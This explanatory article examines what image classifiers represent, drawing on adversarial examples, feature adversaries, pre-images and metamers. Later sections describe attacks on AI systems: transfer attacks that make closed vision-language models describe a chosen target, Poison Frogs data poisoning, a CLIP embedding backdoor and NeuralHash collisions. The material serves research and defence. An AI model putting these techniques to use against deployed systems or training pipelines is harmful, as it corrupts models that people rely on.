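# Adversarial examples and what image classifiers represent

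## What would it mean for a classifier to represent its input?

An image classifier is a trained function that maps an image to one label from a fixed set, such as "Labrador retriever", "beagle" or "ostrich". Most image classifiers since the early 2010s have been deep neural networks, which compute the label in steps called layers. Researchers routinely describe the numbers inside such a network as representations, saying for example that an early layer represents edges and a later one represents ears or dog heads. An adversarial example is an input that someone has constructed so that the classifier's answer differs from what a person would say the input shows. For instance, a tiny change to a photograph of a dog can make the classifier answer "ostrich", even though everyone still sees a dog. Such examples give us a reason to question whether the network represents dogs, since its numbers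 may represent only fur, ears and other properties that usually accompany dogs in photographs.

Adversarial examples entered the literature in 2013 with the first version of *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) and with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the name. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how to make them with one quick calculation.

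### From a photograph to a label

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from Google that interpretability researchers have studied unusually closely. It receives a photograph of a Labrador as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. It receives no other information about the dog, such as a caption, depth measurements or a view from another angle.

The first layer computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixel values and sets every negative result to zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results. A layer turns a list of numbers a into max(0, Wa + b), where training has fixed the weights W and the offsets b. Each resulting number is an activation, and the place in the network that holds it is a unit, or neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes what many of InceptionV1's units respond to. Units in a fairly early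 layer respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit at its own orientation. Later layers have units for floppy ears, and units for dog heads that take input from earlier units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

The network's final layer produces one score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), so raising one logit by 1 multiplies the odds of its label by about 2.7. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest score. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives an example in which a response to a floppy ear in the middle of the network raises the probabilities of "Labrador retriever" and "beagle".

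The internal state at a given layer is the list of activation values that an input produces there. Szegedy and colleagues write x for the image and φ(x) for this list. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, uses "internal state" as a neutral term because it leaves open whether the state represents anything. A photograph produces a different internal state at each layer. In a plain layered network like this one, the state at a given layer contains all the information about the image that later layers can use.

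A gradient lists, for each number that goes into a calculation, how fast the result changes as that number rises. Training takes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to its weights and adjusts them slightly to reduce the error. To make an adversarial example, one keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which pixels to brighten or darken to move the Labrador towards "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues ran a search of this sort on AlexNet, an earlier classifier, and obtained "ostrich" for several unrelated photographs. The average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 steps in an ordinary image file. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), like many papers, reserves the term "adversarial example" for such small changes to a natural image.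 Here the term also covers the opposite failure, in which a person sees that the image now shows something else but the classifier's answer does not change.

### Vehicle and content

Interpretability papers use the word "feature" both for things inside the network and for things in the input, and the confusion matters for this topic. Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network, since weights connect units. The same essay describes neurons for recognising "dog related features, including heads", and heads are parts of dogs. Its glossary defines a feature as "A scalar function of the input", a rule that assigns a number to every image, which is somewhere between the two meanings. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for things in the input, and describe "features of the input"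 as represented by "directions in activation space". But at one point they also count curve detectors, which are inside the network, as features.

Later reviews still disagree about what a feature is. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines it as "a human-interpretable input property", while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as "a geometric structure in the model's activation space". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four candidates in current use, all internal to the model: single neurons, linear directions, the elements of a learned dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit.

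*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the field adopt a standard philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal signal or pattern of activity whose function is to carry information about something external. The content is the external object, property or condition that the vehicle represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content, and the line need not share the river's properties. Below, "feature" means a property of the input, such as fur or a texture. A feature direction is the direction in activation space that carries information about that feature inside the network.

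A direction is a weighted combination of units. Researchers look for directions because individual units often don't correspond to individual features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. If features correspond to directions, the internal state is a weighted sum of those directions. For a photograph with fur at strength 2 and floppy ears at strength 1, the state is 2W_fur + W_ears plus terms for whatever else is in the picture, where each W is the direction for that feature.

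To find out what a unit or a direction represents, researchers usually start by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for what they share. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Szegedy and colleagues found that the images collected for randomly chosen directions looked just as meaningful as those collected for single units. A reading-group commentary, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, raised the worry that people are very good at finding a theme in random collections, which counts against both results.

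Olah and colleagues offer much better evidence for their curve units. They tested the units with synthetic curves, rotated the images to see neighbouring units take over, worked out the mechanism from the weights, and then set weights by hand that closely mimicked the originals. But they concede that some other, rare stimulus might also make the units fire. That concession matters more here than it would for most purposes, because an adversarial example is a rare stimulus that somebody has searched for.

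### What a late layer might be about

Suppose the Labrador photograph has produced some state near the top of the network. That state could be about the dog that was photographed, the pattern of pixel values, or a set of features in the photograph, such as a furry texture, floppy ear shapes and a dark round nose. Philosophers call the dog distal, because it is out in the world, and the pixels proximal, because they are what reaches the system. The features are also proximal, but they are more abstract than the pixels, since many pixel patterns share the same furry texture.

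These candidates are hard to tell apart when the classifier is right, but they differ in what counts as an error. Suppose a photograph of a plush slipper with fur and two floppy ears produces the same late state as the Labrador did. If the state is about a dog, it misrepresents the slipper, because there is no dog. If it is about fur and floppy ears, it is true, since the slipper has both, and the mistake occurs only in the step from features to label. If it is about the pixels, it can hardly be wrong, because it is calculated from them.

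Interpretability researchers have run into this ambiguity too. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an online essay by a philosopher who works on representation, gives as a typical open question whether a vision model is representing dogs or "just representing fluffy looking things". Olah and colleagues write that people in the field have trouble even stating their views because they lack clear language to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from "an object detector".

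A classifier represents dogs directly if some internal state has dogs as its content, so that the state is false when no dog is present. It represents dogs only through features if its states represent only fur, ears and similar features. The connection to dogs then comes from the training photographs, where those features usually accompanied dogs, and from the people who wrote the labels. A classifier can represent dogs directly in this sense even if it reaches its answer through intermediate steps.

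### Causes and contents

Every late state in a deep network results from earlier ones, and where researchers have traced the path, it runs through responses to things like edges, curves, fur and snouts. This doesn't by itself show that the late state represents fur and snouts, though it is easy to infer that it does.

That inference applies equally to fur, because the response to fur results from responses to small edges and patches of colour, which result from pixel values. If a state were always about whatever lies on the causal path to it, every state in every classifier would be about pixels, and the feature view would be no different from the pixel view. Human vision also works in stages, starting from light on the retina, but few people conclude that people never see dogs. Someone who holds that a classifier represents only features needs a further reason for stopping at that level.

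The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. People call a unit that responds to dog heads a "dog-head detector" and then treat the name as evidence of what the unit represents. The details of the circuit do give the name some support. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing heads along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other and later feed into units that respond to both. Some of these units respond to a head and neck only when the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the network had not settled for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any order, though they also found more direct routes by which the parts influence the head units. On the feature view, the list of features therefore has to include arrangements of parts as well as textures. A slipper is less likely to have everything on that list, but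 the list still contains only properties of the image, and a good enough model of a dog would satisfy it.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that in some cases an internal state's causal role, meaning what produces it and what it goes on to produce, captures its content. But the argument assumes that the computation's inputs and outputs already have contents. For the Labrador photograph, the input's content is in dispute, so something other than the classifier's causal structure has to determine whether the input counts as a dog or as an array of brightness values.

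The loose sense in which machine-learning papers call any layer's activity "a representation of the input" doesn't help either. As Baker and colleagues explain, this sense requires only that a state depend statistically on what it represents. Their example is a kind of cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. By this standard, the cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world and a small element of some texture, all at once. A late state in a classifier would likewise represent the dog, the fur and the pixels, so there would be no dispute about which of them it represents. The loose sense also gives no basis for calling a state wrong. Stricter theories of content add something to statistical dependence, but they disagree about whether it should be the state's history, its function or how later processing uses it.

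### Why shared states seem to matter

If two images x and x′ produce the same internal state at some layer, so that φ(x) = φ(x′), the network cannot distinguish them after that layer. The later activations, logits and label are the same for both.

Sharing a late state between different images is harmless by itself, and even necessary. InceptionV1 reduces 150,528 input numbers to 1,024 at its last hidden layer, so it has to discard a great deal, and a good classifier will give very similar late states to two photographs of one dog taken a second apart. This sharing also makes the pixel candidate less plausible for late layers, since a state that many pixel patterns share cannot single out one of them. It becomes a problem when people see entirely different things in the two images. Suppose x shows a dog and x′ does not. One may say that the shared state is about a dog and is false of x′, or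 that it is about some property that both images have and that people do not notice or care about, rather than about a dog. The second reading is the feature view, and pairs of this kind look like evidence for it.

Goodfellow and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the small-change examples alone. They wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village. But the ostrich pictures show only that images which look alike to people can get different labels. The argument from shared states requires images that look different to people but have matching internal states. Matching labels are not enough, since two inputs can share a label while their states remain far apart. The most direct test is to try to build a feature adversary, a slightly altered photograph whose internal state matches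 that of another image chosen in advance.

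## Can a slightly altered image take on the internal state of a different image?

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) showed in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* that a slightly altered image can take on the internal state of a different image, and they named such images feature adversaries. In one example, they changed the pixels in a photograph of a car so slightly that people still see the same car, but the activations late in the network became almost identical to those for a photograph of a dog.

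### The search

The method needs a source image x_s, which supplies the appearance, and a guide image x_g, which supplies the internal state. It searches for an image x that solves this problem:

minimise ‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x_g)‖² subject to |x_i − x_s,i| < δ for every i

Here φ_k(x) is the internal state that x produces at layer k. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, so we minimise the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of activations. Each x_i is one colour value of one pixel, and δ is the most that any of these values may differ from the source. An optimiser uses the gradient of the distance to adjust the pixels within this limit, without using the labels.

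Most of the experiments used δ = 10 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, so no colour value could change by more than about 4% of that range. The cap applied to every pixel, which ruled out a large change in one spot. Sabour and colleagues inspected the altered images themselves and found no visible trace of the guide. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) later asked people to sort altered images from clean ones. With a cap of 8, people picked out 27% of the altered images and wrongly flagged about 7% of the clean ones. With a cap of 16, they picked out 42% and wrongly flagged 2%. That study used a different method to alter the images, but its results suggest that a change of 10 is easy to miss but not strictly invisible.

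### How close the states come

The main test network was Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet. It takes in 154,587 numbers and has 4,096 activations in its last hidden layer, FC7. For each of 100 random pairs of images, the source was altered to match the guide's activations at FC7. Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's label. Five other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

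Labels are a crude measure, so Sabour and colleagues also compared distances. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with the source's state at (0, 5) and the guide's at (3, 1), a distance of 5. If the altered image reaches (3, 1.6), it is 0.6 from the guide, and the ratio is 0.6/5 = 0.12. At Caffenet's FC7, the average ratio was 0.32 with δ = 5, 0.12 with δ = 10, and 0.05 with δ = 25.

Whether 0.12 counts as close depends on how far apart ordinary photographs are. Across more than 20,000 pairs, the altered image was typically much nearer to its guide than other photographs of the guide's class were to their own nearest neighbours. In another test, on 100 pairs per network, Sabour and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of the altered image's state with those of the guide's state. GoogLeNet in the table is another name for InceptionV1.

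| Network | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared |
|---|---|---|
| Caffenet | 71% | 95% |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% |
| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% |
| AlexNet trained on scenes | 91% | 100% |
| AlexNet trained on scenes and objects | 85% | 100% |

A state can be near the guide's and still be unlike any that a natural photograph produces, as a point slightly above a sheet of paper is near the sheet but not on it. To check for this, Sabour and colleagues fitted a flattened Gaussian distribution to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and compared how probable the altered image's state was under it with how probable the five remaining neighbours and some more distant ones were. They also compared the directions from the altered image's state to nearby states. Points on a sheet lie in many directions from a point on it, but in roughly the same direction from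 a point off it. By both measures the altered image's state looked like that of an ordinary photograph. The results were much the same whether the guide came from the training photographs or from photographs the network had not trained on, so memorised training images do not explain them.

These results are partly built in, because the search had already pulled the altered image's internal state close to the guide's, and any state close enough to the guide's will score much as it does. The comparison with ordinary label-changing attacks is more informative. Sabour and colleagues ran similar tests on adversarial examples made by the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which is designed only to produce a wrong label. The internal states of those examples were not close to their nearest natural neighbour and did not fit the cloud of states around it.

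The two attacks also differ in which units they activate. Of the FC7 units active for either the source or the altered image, 39% were active for both in label-changing attacks, but only 12% were in feature adversaries. A label-changing attack therefore preserves much of the source's internal state.

### Where the match stops

The FC7 states are close, with a ratio of 0.12, but they aren't identical, and the strict form of the argument from shared states requires φ(x) = φ(x′). The existing later layers treat the two states alike, but another way of reading the same layer might still separate them. A detector that reads internal states could perhaps use this difference.

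The altered image's internal state in the early layers still resembles the source's. For feature adversaries matched at FC7, the share of active units in common with the source rises from 12% at FC7 to 33% at the fifth convolutional layer, 60% at the third and 78% at the first. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the states at various layers, the reconstructions from lower layers looked more like the source, and those from higher layers looked like the guide. Searches aimed at an early layer were less successful. At the second convolutional layer the distance ratio was still 0.66 with δ = 10, and at the third a reconstruction showed a mixture of the two images.

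The activations for the car and Max differ in the network's early layers, but the difference mostly disappears in later ones. Conclusions drawn from feature adversaries about what the network represents therefore apply only to its late layers.

The method failed in some cases. With handwritten digits and other small images, Sabour and colleagues often had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible. On a Caffenet trained further to recognise photographic styles, the search at FC7 often stopped before the state came near the guide's. It worked well one layer later, on the scores for each label. Sabour and colleagues suspected that the extra training had distorted FC7, so that the distance between two states there no longer reflected what the photographs show.

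### Untrained networks collide too

To find out whether training causes the effect, Sabour and colleagues gave Caffenet random weights and repeated the search. At FC7 with δ = 10, the average ratio was 0.26 for ordinary random weights. It was 0.12 for random weights whose directions were at right angles to one another, the same as in the trained network. They concluded that feature adversaries may be a property of the network's architecture. The effect may not even require a neural network. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) credits earlier work by Tatu and colleagues with giving any two images nearly identical descriptions in SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing image patches that was in common use before deep networks.

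Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that classifiers have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Sabour and colleagues tested this for feature adversaries by replacing the network with its best linear approximation around the source image and repeating the search. The distance to the guide never fell below about 80% of its starting value. In the real network, it fell to 50% or less at every layer from the second convolutional layer up. Near-linearity therefore doesn't seem to explain feature adversaries, though it may explain other adversarial examples.

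Nobody would say that an untrained network with random weights represents dogs or fur, yet its states collide about as readily as a trained network's. Collisions are therefore evidence about the geometry of the map from pixels to activations, which has so many inputs that small changes to all of them can add up to a large change in later layers. They don't by themselves show that training produced states about fur rather than states about dogs.

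The car example is also a problem for the simplest version of the feature view. Unlike the plush slipper, the altered car has neither fur nor floppy ears. If the late state is about fur, it misrepresents the car, just as it would if it were about a dog. To avoid this, a defender of the feature view has to say that the state is about a finer property of the pixels, which people can't see but which the small changes really did add to the photograph.

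### Current encoders and vision-language models

Caffenet dates from 2014, and a feature adversary made for one of these old networks carried over poorly to the others. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but they usually didn't give the guide's label, so the match was largely specific to the network used in the search. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues later got better results with a similar search that pushed, for instance, a dog's activations towards a plane's. On small images sorted into ten classes, their method beat the best earlier ones by over 30% at making a second network give the chosen label. The success rate depended heavily on the choice of layer.

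Most recent work concerns vision-language models, which are language models that can also take images as input. Typically an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and the language model works from those. A common encoder is CLIP, which training has taught to give a photograph and its caption similar lists. Outsiders cannot compute gradients for commercial models, so researchers run the search on several public encoders and then try the result on the commercial model. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) states the problem as follows, again with only small changes to the source allowed:

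minimise Σ_j W_j · L_j(f_j(x), f_j(x_t))

This is the 2015 problem summed over several networks. The target image x_t corresponds to the guide, f_j(x) is what the j-th encoder computes from x, L_j measures the mismatch, and W_j is that encoder's weight in the sum.

Zhao and colleagues tried their version on models current in autumn 2026. They matched many cropped views of the source to the target, using four CLIP encoders at once. With a cap of 16, the attack succeeded on 60% of 100 image pairs for GPT-6 Astra, 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, it succeeded on 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The next table comes from a separate run that varied the cap, so its figures for a cap of 16 differ slightly.

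| Model | Cap of 4 | Cap of 8 | Cap of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |

"Success" is a fairly loose standard here. The vision-language model describes the altered image, and a second language model scores how well the description fits the target. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) tested fourteen models and required a score above 0.5, which it took to mean that the two images have the same subject. Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3. They also checked descriptions against a few keywords that people had written for each target, and GPT-6 Astra's description contained all of them in only 20% of cases.

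The plain method, which matches whole images in one encoder, rarely works on these models. In the same comparison, an earlier attack of this kind succeeded in 0% to 3% of cases on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. This agrees with the old finding that a match made in one network is mostly specific to that network. A match that holds in several encoders and across many crops transfers much better to other models, presumably because different encoders have learned to respond to some of the same things.

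These newer images may also contain something of the target. Zhao and colleagues report that in successful cases the added pattern shows clearer shapes related to the target, whereas the changes in the 2015 images had no obvious structure. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) computes a single pattern meant to steer any image towards one chosen target. Such a pattern can't depend on the details of the source image, so it must carry the target's signal itself. If the altered car image contains a faint but real trace of a dog, a state that registers the trace is less of a mistake than it first appeared, and it is harder to claim that the two images show entirely different things.

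How much of the 2015 result still holds depends on the model. The same kind of search is now routine on public encoders. Outsiders can't read the internal states of commercial models, so the evidence there comes from how the models describe the altered images. A model may describe the target image even if its whole internal state doesn't match. Reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from these attacks. OpenAI's o3 sometimes zoomed in on a suspicious area and called it uncertain, but still gave an answer close to the target. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, from October 2026, still describes the success of earlier methods on closed models as limited.

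Direct access to the model makes an attack much easier. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks meant to produce a chosen caption rather than a chosen internal state. The attacks succeeded almost every time on LLaVA, an open vision-language model with an ordinary CLIP encoder. An encoder trained to resist small changes helped when the changes were very small but mostly failed at a cap of 8. The paper's own training method suppressed the attacks.

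### Poisoned data, image hashes and shielded artwork

The same effect occurs when people use internal states to compare images or learn from them. In *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues used it to corrupt training data. To make a classifier label a particular photograph of a fish as a dog, an attacker slightly alters a photograph of a dog until its internal state in a late layer nearly matches the fish's. This is called a feature collision. The altered picture still looks like a dog and has the label "dog", so a person checking the data sees nothing wrong. When someone trains a new final layer on this data, that layer learns to put the altered dog on the dog side of its boundary. The unaltered photograph of the fish has almost the same state, so the layer classifies it as a dog too.

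In an experiment with a fixed InceptionV3 network and a new final layer, one poisoned image was enough for the attack to succeed every time. The attack was much harder when the whole network continued to train, because the early layers could then learn to separate the two images' internal states again. It then needed dozens of poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target. Two images that share an internal state under one set of weights may therefore no longer share it after further training.

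*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) proposes a defense against a kind of attack that can also give different images similar embeddings. The attacker adds a small visual mark to some training images and pairs them with a chosen caption, so the encoder learns to move the embedding of any image with that mark towards the caption's embedding. This attack creates the collision by changing the model's weights, whereas a feature adversary exploits a collision that the weights already allow.

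Many systems use perceptual hashing to recognise copies of a known picture. A perceptual hash is a short code that should stay the same when an image is resized or recompressed, but differ between different images. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to use a neural network called NeuralHash to check photographs being uploaded to iCloud against hashes of known child sexual abuse images. The network computes a list of numbers from the image, combines them into 96 sums and keeps only whether each sum is positive or negative. Within weeks, a developer had extracted a version of the network from Apple's software, and others had published pairs of unrelated images with the same hash. The first pair was a dog and a patch of grey noise.

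These hashes match exactly, but the internal states that produced them can differ, because two quite different lists of numbers can have the same 96 signs. Collisions also turned up without any attack. Brad Dwyer of the company Roboflow searched ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found two pairs of photographs that showed different objects but had identical hashes. One pair showed a nail and a ski. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, that a second hash on its servers would check every match, and that no person would review an account until it had about 30 matches. Apple postponed the plan that September and abandoned it in December 2022.

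Artists have used this effect to protect their work. Glaze, which a group at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes small changes to a digital artwork so that an image encoder computes features typical of a different style. A charcoal portrait may still look like charcoal to people while its features resemble those of an abstract painting. A generator trained on such pictures to imitate the artist should then learn the wrong style. Nightshade, from the same group, shifts the features towards those of a different object, so that pictures of dogs might teach a generator to draw cats when asked for dogs.

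Both tools have since become much less effective. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues found that simple steps, such as enlarging the picture with an off-the-shelf program, were enough to make imitation work again. In 2025, security researchers presented LightShed, which detects Nightshade's changes with over 99% accuracy and removes most of their effect. Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in their own images. When a diffusion model (a type of image generator) largely redrew the images before testing, their success rate against three older commercial models fell to between 6% and 8%. Artists have to choose the changes before posting a picture, but anyone who trains on it later can use a new encoder or a new way to remove them.

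## How much can an input change while the internal state stays the same?

A feature adversary changes an image slightly but moves the classifier's internal state a long way. Researchers can also hold the internal state fixed and let the image change without limit. The set of all inputs that produce a given internal state or output is called its pre-image. In the pre-images of states late in the network, researchers have found pictures of unrelated objects and patterns that look like noise. This makes it harder to claim that a state is about dogs, for example, than if every image in its pre-image showed a dog.

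### Pre-images and how they nest

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines three pre-images for an image x, using F_i(x) for the internal state at layer i, F(x) for the logits and D(x) for the label.

- The layer pre-image contains every x* with F_i(x*) = F_i(x).
- The logit pre-image contains every x* with F(x*) = F(x).
- The decision pre-image contains every x* with D(x*) = D(x).

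Each set lies inside the next. Images that share a state at layer i share everything computed after it, including the logits, and therefore the label, which depends only on which logit is largest. But images with the same label can have different logits, such as (5, 1) and (3, 2), and images with the same logits can have different states at layer i.

Different inputs can produce the same internal state. Suppose a small layer's state is ReLU(Wx), where ReLU sets negative values to zero and W = [[1,1,0],[0,1,1]]. The first unit adds the first two input values, and the second adds the last two. The inputs (3, 1, 2) and (4, 0, 3) both give (4, 3). They differ by (1, −1, 1), which W maps to (0, 0), so adding any multiple of that difference to an input leaves the state unchanged. Every input of the form (3+t, 1−t, 2+t) therefore gives (4, 3). If input values can't be negative, t runs from −2 to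 1, and the pre-image of (4, 3) is the line segment from (1, 3, 0) to (4, 0, 3).

ReLU changed nothing in that example because both sums were positive. It also loses information when sums are negative, which can happen because many networks first subtract an average brightness from each pixel. The input (−3, −1, −2) gives sums of −4 and −3, and (−5, 0, −2) gives −5 and −2, but ReLU turns both pairs into (0, 0). The pre-image of (0, 0) is a whole region of inputs. Max pooling, which many image classifiers use to shrink a layer, keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, so it turns both (3, 1, 2, 0) and (3, 3, 0, 1) into 3.

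InceptionV1, a real classifier, has 150,528 inputs and 1,024 late activations. A linear map from those inputs to those activations would send at least 149,504 independent directions to zero, and the network behaves roughly like a linear map for small changes around a given photograph. But we can't tell from this count what the images in the pre-image look like, and they could all be slightly different pictures of the same dog.

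### Different pictures with the same 1,000 logits

Jacobsen and colleagues asked whether a pre-image contains images that people would classify differently. They write o(x) for the class that a person, or another trusted judge, would assign to x. An invariance-based adversarial example is an image x* that has the same layer state, logits or label as x, although o(x*) ≠ o(x).

The same image can be an adversarial example of both this kind and the ordinary kind, depending on which image it is compared with. Suppose a classifier labels a slightly altered photograph of a car "dog". Compared with the original photograph, it is an ordinary adversarial example, because the label has changed but the subject hasn't. It also gets the same label as a photograph of a dog, despite showing a different subject, so it is an example of the other kind too. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that classifiers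 are too sensitive to some changes and too insensitive to others. Kamberov's *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* studies an extreme case of the oversensitivity, in which people can't tell two images apart but a classifier labels them differently.

In an ordinary network, one has to search for inputs that produce the same internal state, and the match is only approximate. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network in which every step can be undone exactly. Its output has as many numbers as its input. The label depends only on the first 1,000, which are the logits, z_s. The rest are called z_n.

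We can make the small layer above invertible in the same way by dropping the ReLU and adding a third unit that copies the first input value. The input (3, 1, 2) then gives (4, 3, 3). We treat the first two outputs as logits and leave the third unused. If we change the third output from 3 to 4 and run the calculation backwards, we get the input (4, 0, 3), which has the same logits as (3, 1, 2).

Jacobsen and colleagues did this with photographs. They took the logits from one image and the unused variables from another, and ran the network backwards:

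x_new = F⁻¹(z_s from image A, z_n from image B)

The resulting picture looked like image B but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as image A, so the network assigned both images the same probability for each label. The same method could combine almost any image content with any set of logits. The network's top label was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs, a rate comparable to those of two widely used classifiers of the time, VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet50 (24.7%).

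The claim in the paper's abstract that one can change an image's content "without changing the hidden activations" is too strong. An invertible network can't give two different images the same complete state, because the input must be recoverable from that state. Image A and the mixture share only the 1,000 logits, the numbers that determine the label. The logits are a small part of the output, so it isn't surprising that most of a picture's appearance comes from the other numbers. It is more informative that the mixture was a fairly natural picture of B's subject. If the logits had carried most of what makes A a picture of a dog, one would expect some of the dog to show.

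To check that the result didn't depend on invertibility, Jacobsen and colleagues applied Sabour and colleagues' search method to the logits of ResNet152, an ordinary deep classifier. They again found images with different content and nearly the same logits.

Jacobsen and colleagues also tested a problem in which the right answer is set by definition. Points lie on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and the network has to classify each point by its sphere. The trained network got every test point right, yet they found planes in which they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. They found no such errors on planes through randomly chosen points.

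A classifier can do this by using only some of the coordinates. Jacobsen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gilmer and colleagues, in which networks learned to ignore up to 60% of the relevant dimensions and still scored almost perfectly. Suppose a classifier adds up the squares of only 40 of the 100 coordinates. The sum is about 0.4 for a typical point on the inner sphere and about 40 for one on the outer sphere, so the classifier hardly ever errs. But if we increase the other 60 coordinates of a typical inner point until their squares add up to 99.6, the point moves to the outer sphere while the classifier's sum stays at 0.4. Here we know that the classifier should use the sum of all 100 squares, but it uses a partial sum that almost always indicates the same sphere.

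### Why ordinary training allows this

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that this gives the network no reason to use everything in an image that bears on its class. They measure information as mutual information, I(y; z), which is how much knowing z reduces one's uncertainty about the label y. Since the invertible network loses nothing,

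I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term measures what the unused variables would add once the logits are known. If fur alone identifies every dog in the training photographs and the logits depend only on fur, this term is zero. The unused variables may describe the snout accurately, but adding that description to the logits wouldn't reduce the error. The network starts to make mistakes only on images where fur no longer identifies dogs.

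Their remedy is a second classifier that tries to read the label from the unused variables, while the main network learns to prevent it:

minimise over the network, maximise over the second classifier: −Σ y_i log p_i(z_s) + Σ y_i log q_i(z_n)

Here y_i is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, p_i is the main network's probability for label i, and q_i is the second classifier's. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second term rewards the network for removing information about the class from z_n, and because the network can't destroy information, it must move it into the logits. They also add a term that stabilises training. They prove that if z_n ends up with no information about the label, the logits will keep all of the information about it even after a shift in the kind of images. The proof assumes that the shift adds no class information to z_n, and that z_n doesn't make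 the logits more informative when the two are read together.

On handwritten digits, the new loss had the intended effect. Changing the unused variables could turn one digit into another without changing the logits after ordinary training, but it changed only the handwriting style after training with the new loss. Jacobsen and colleagues then made a harder test by adding a clue to the digit in each training image. In one version the clue was the position of a single pixel at the edge, and in the other it was the background texture. The table gives the error rates on test images where the clue was missing or scrambled. All three networks made almost no errors on images with the clue.

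| Network and training | Pixel clue removed | Texture clue scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two invertible networks, where the new loss cut error by about 22 percentage points in one test and 14 in the other. Even so, the network still misclassified more than a third of the digits because one pixel was missing. The argument about cross-entropy therefore seems right but incomplete, and the proposed loss is only a partial solution.

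### Model metamers

The pictures made with the invertible network start from real photographs. Another method starts from random noise and searches for any input that produces the target internal state. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used this method on networks that process images and sounds in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, and asked people what they saw or heard. The paper calls the resulting inputs model metamers, after the metamers of colour science, which are physically different lights that people see as the same colour.

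They first recorded the activations A that a natural image produces at some stage of a network. Then they started from noise and repeatedly adjusted the input to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ is the list of activations that the adjusted input produces. Each search took 24,000 steps. When the chosen stage ended in a ReLU they had to adapt the method, because a unit stuck at zero has a gradient of zero and gives the search no direction. They computed the gradient as if the ReLU were absent at that stage.

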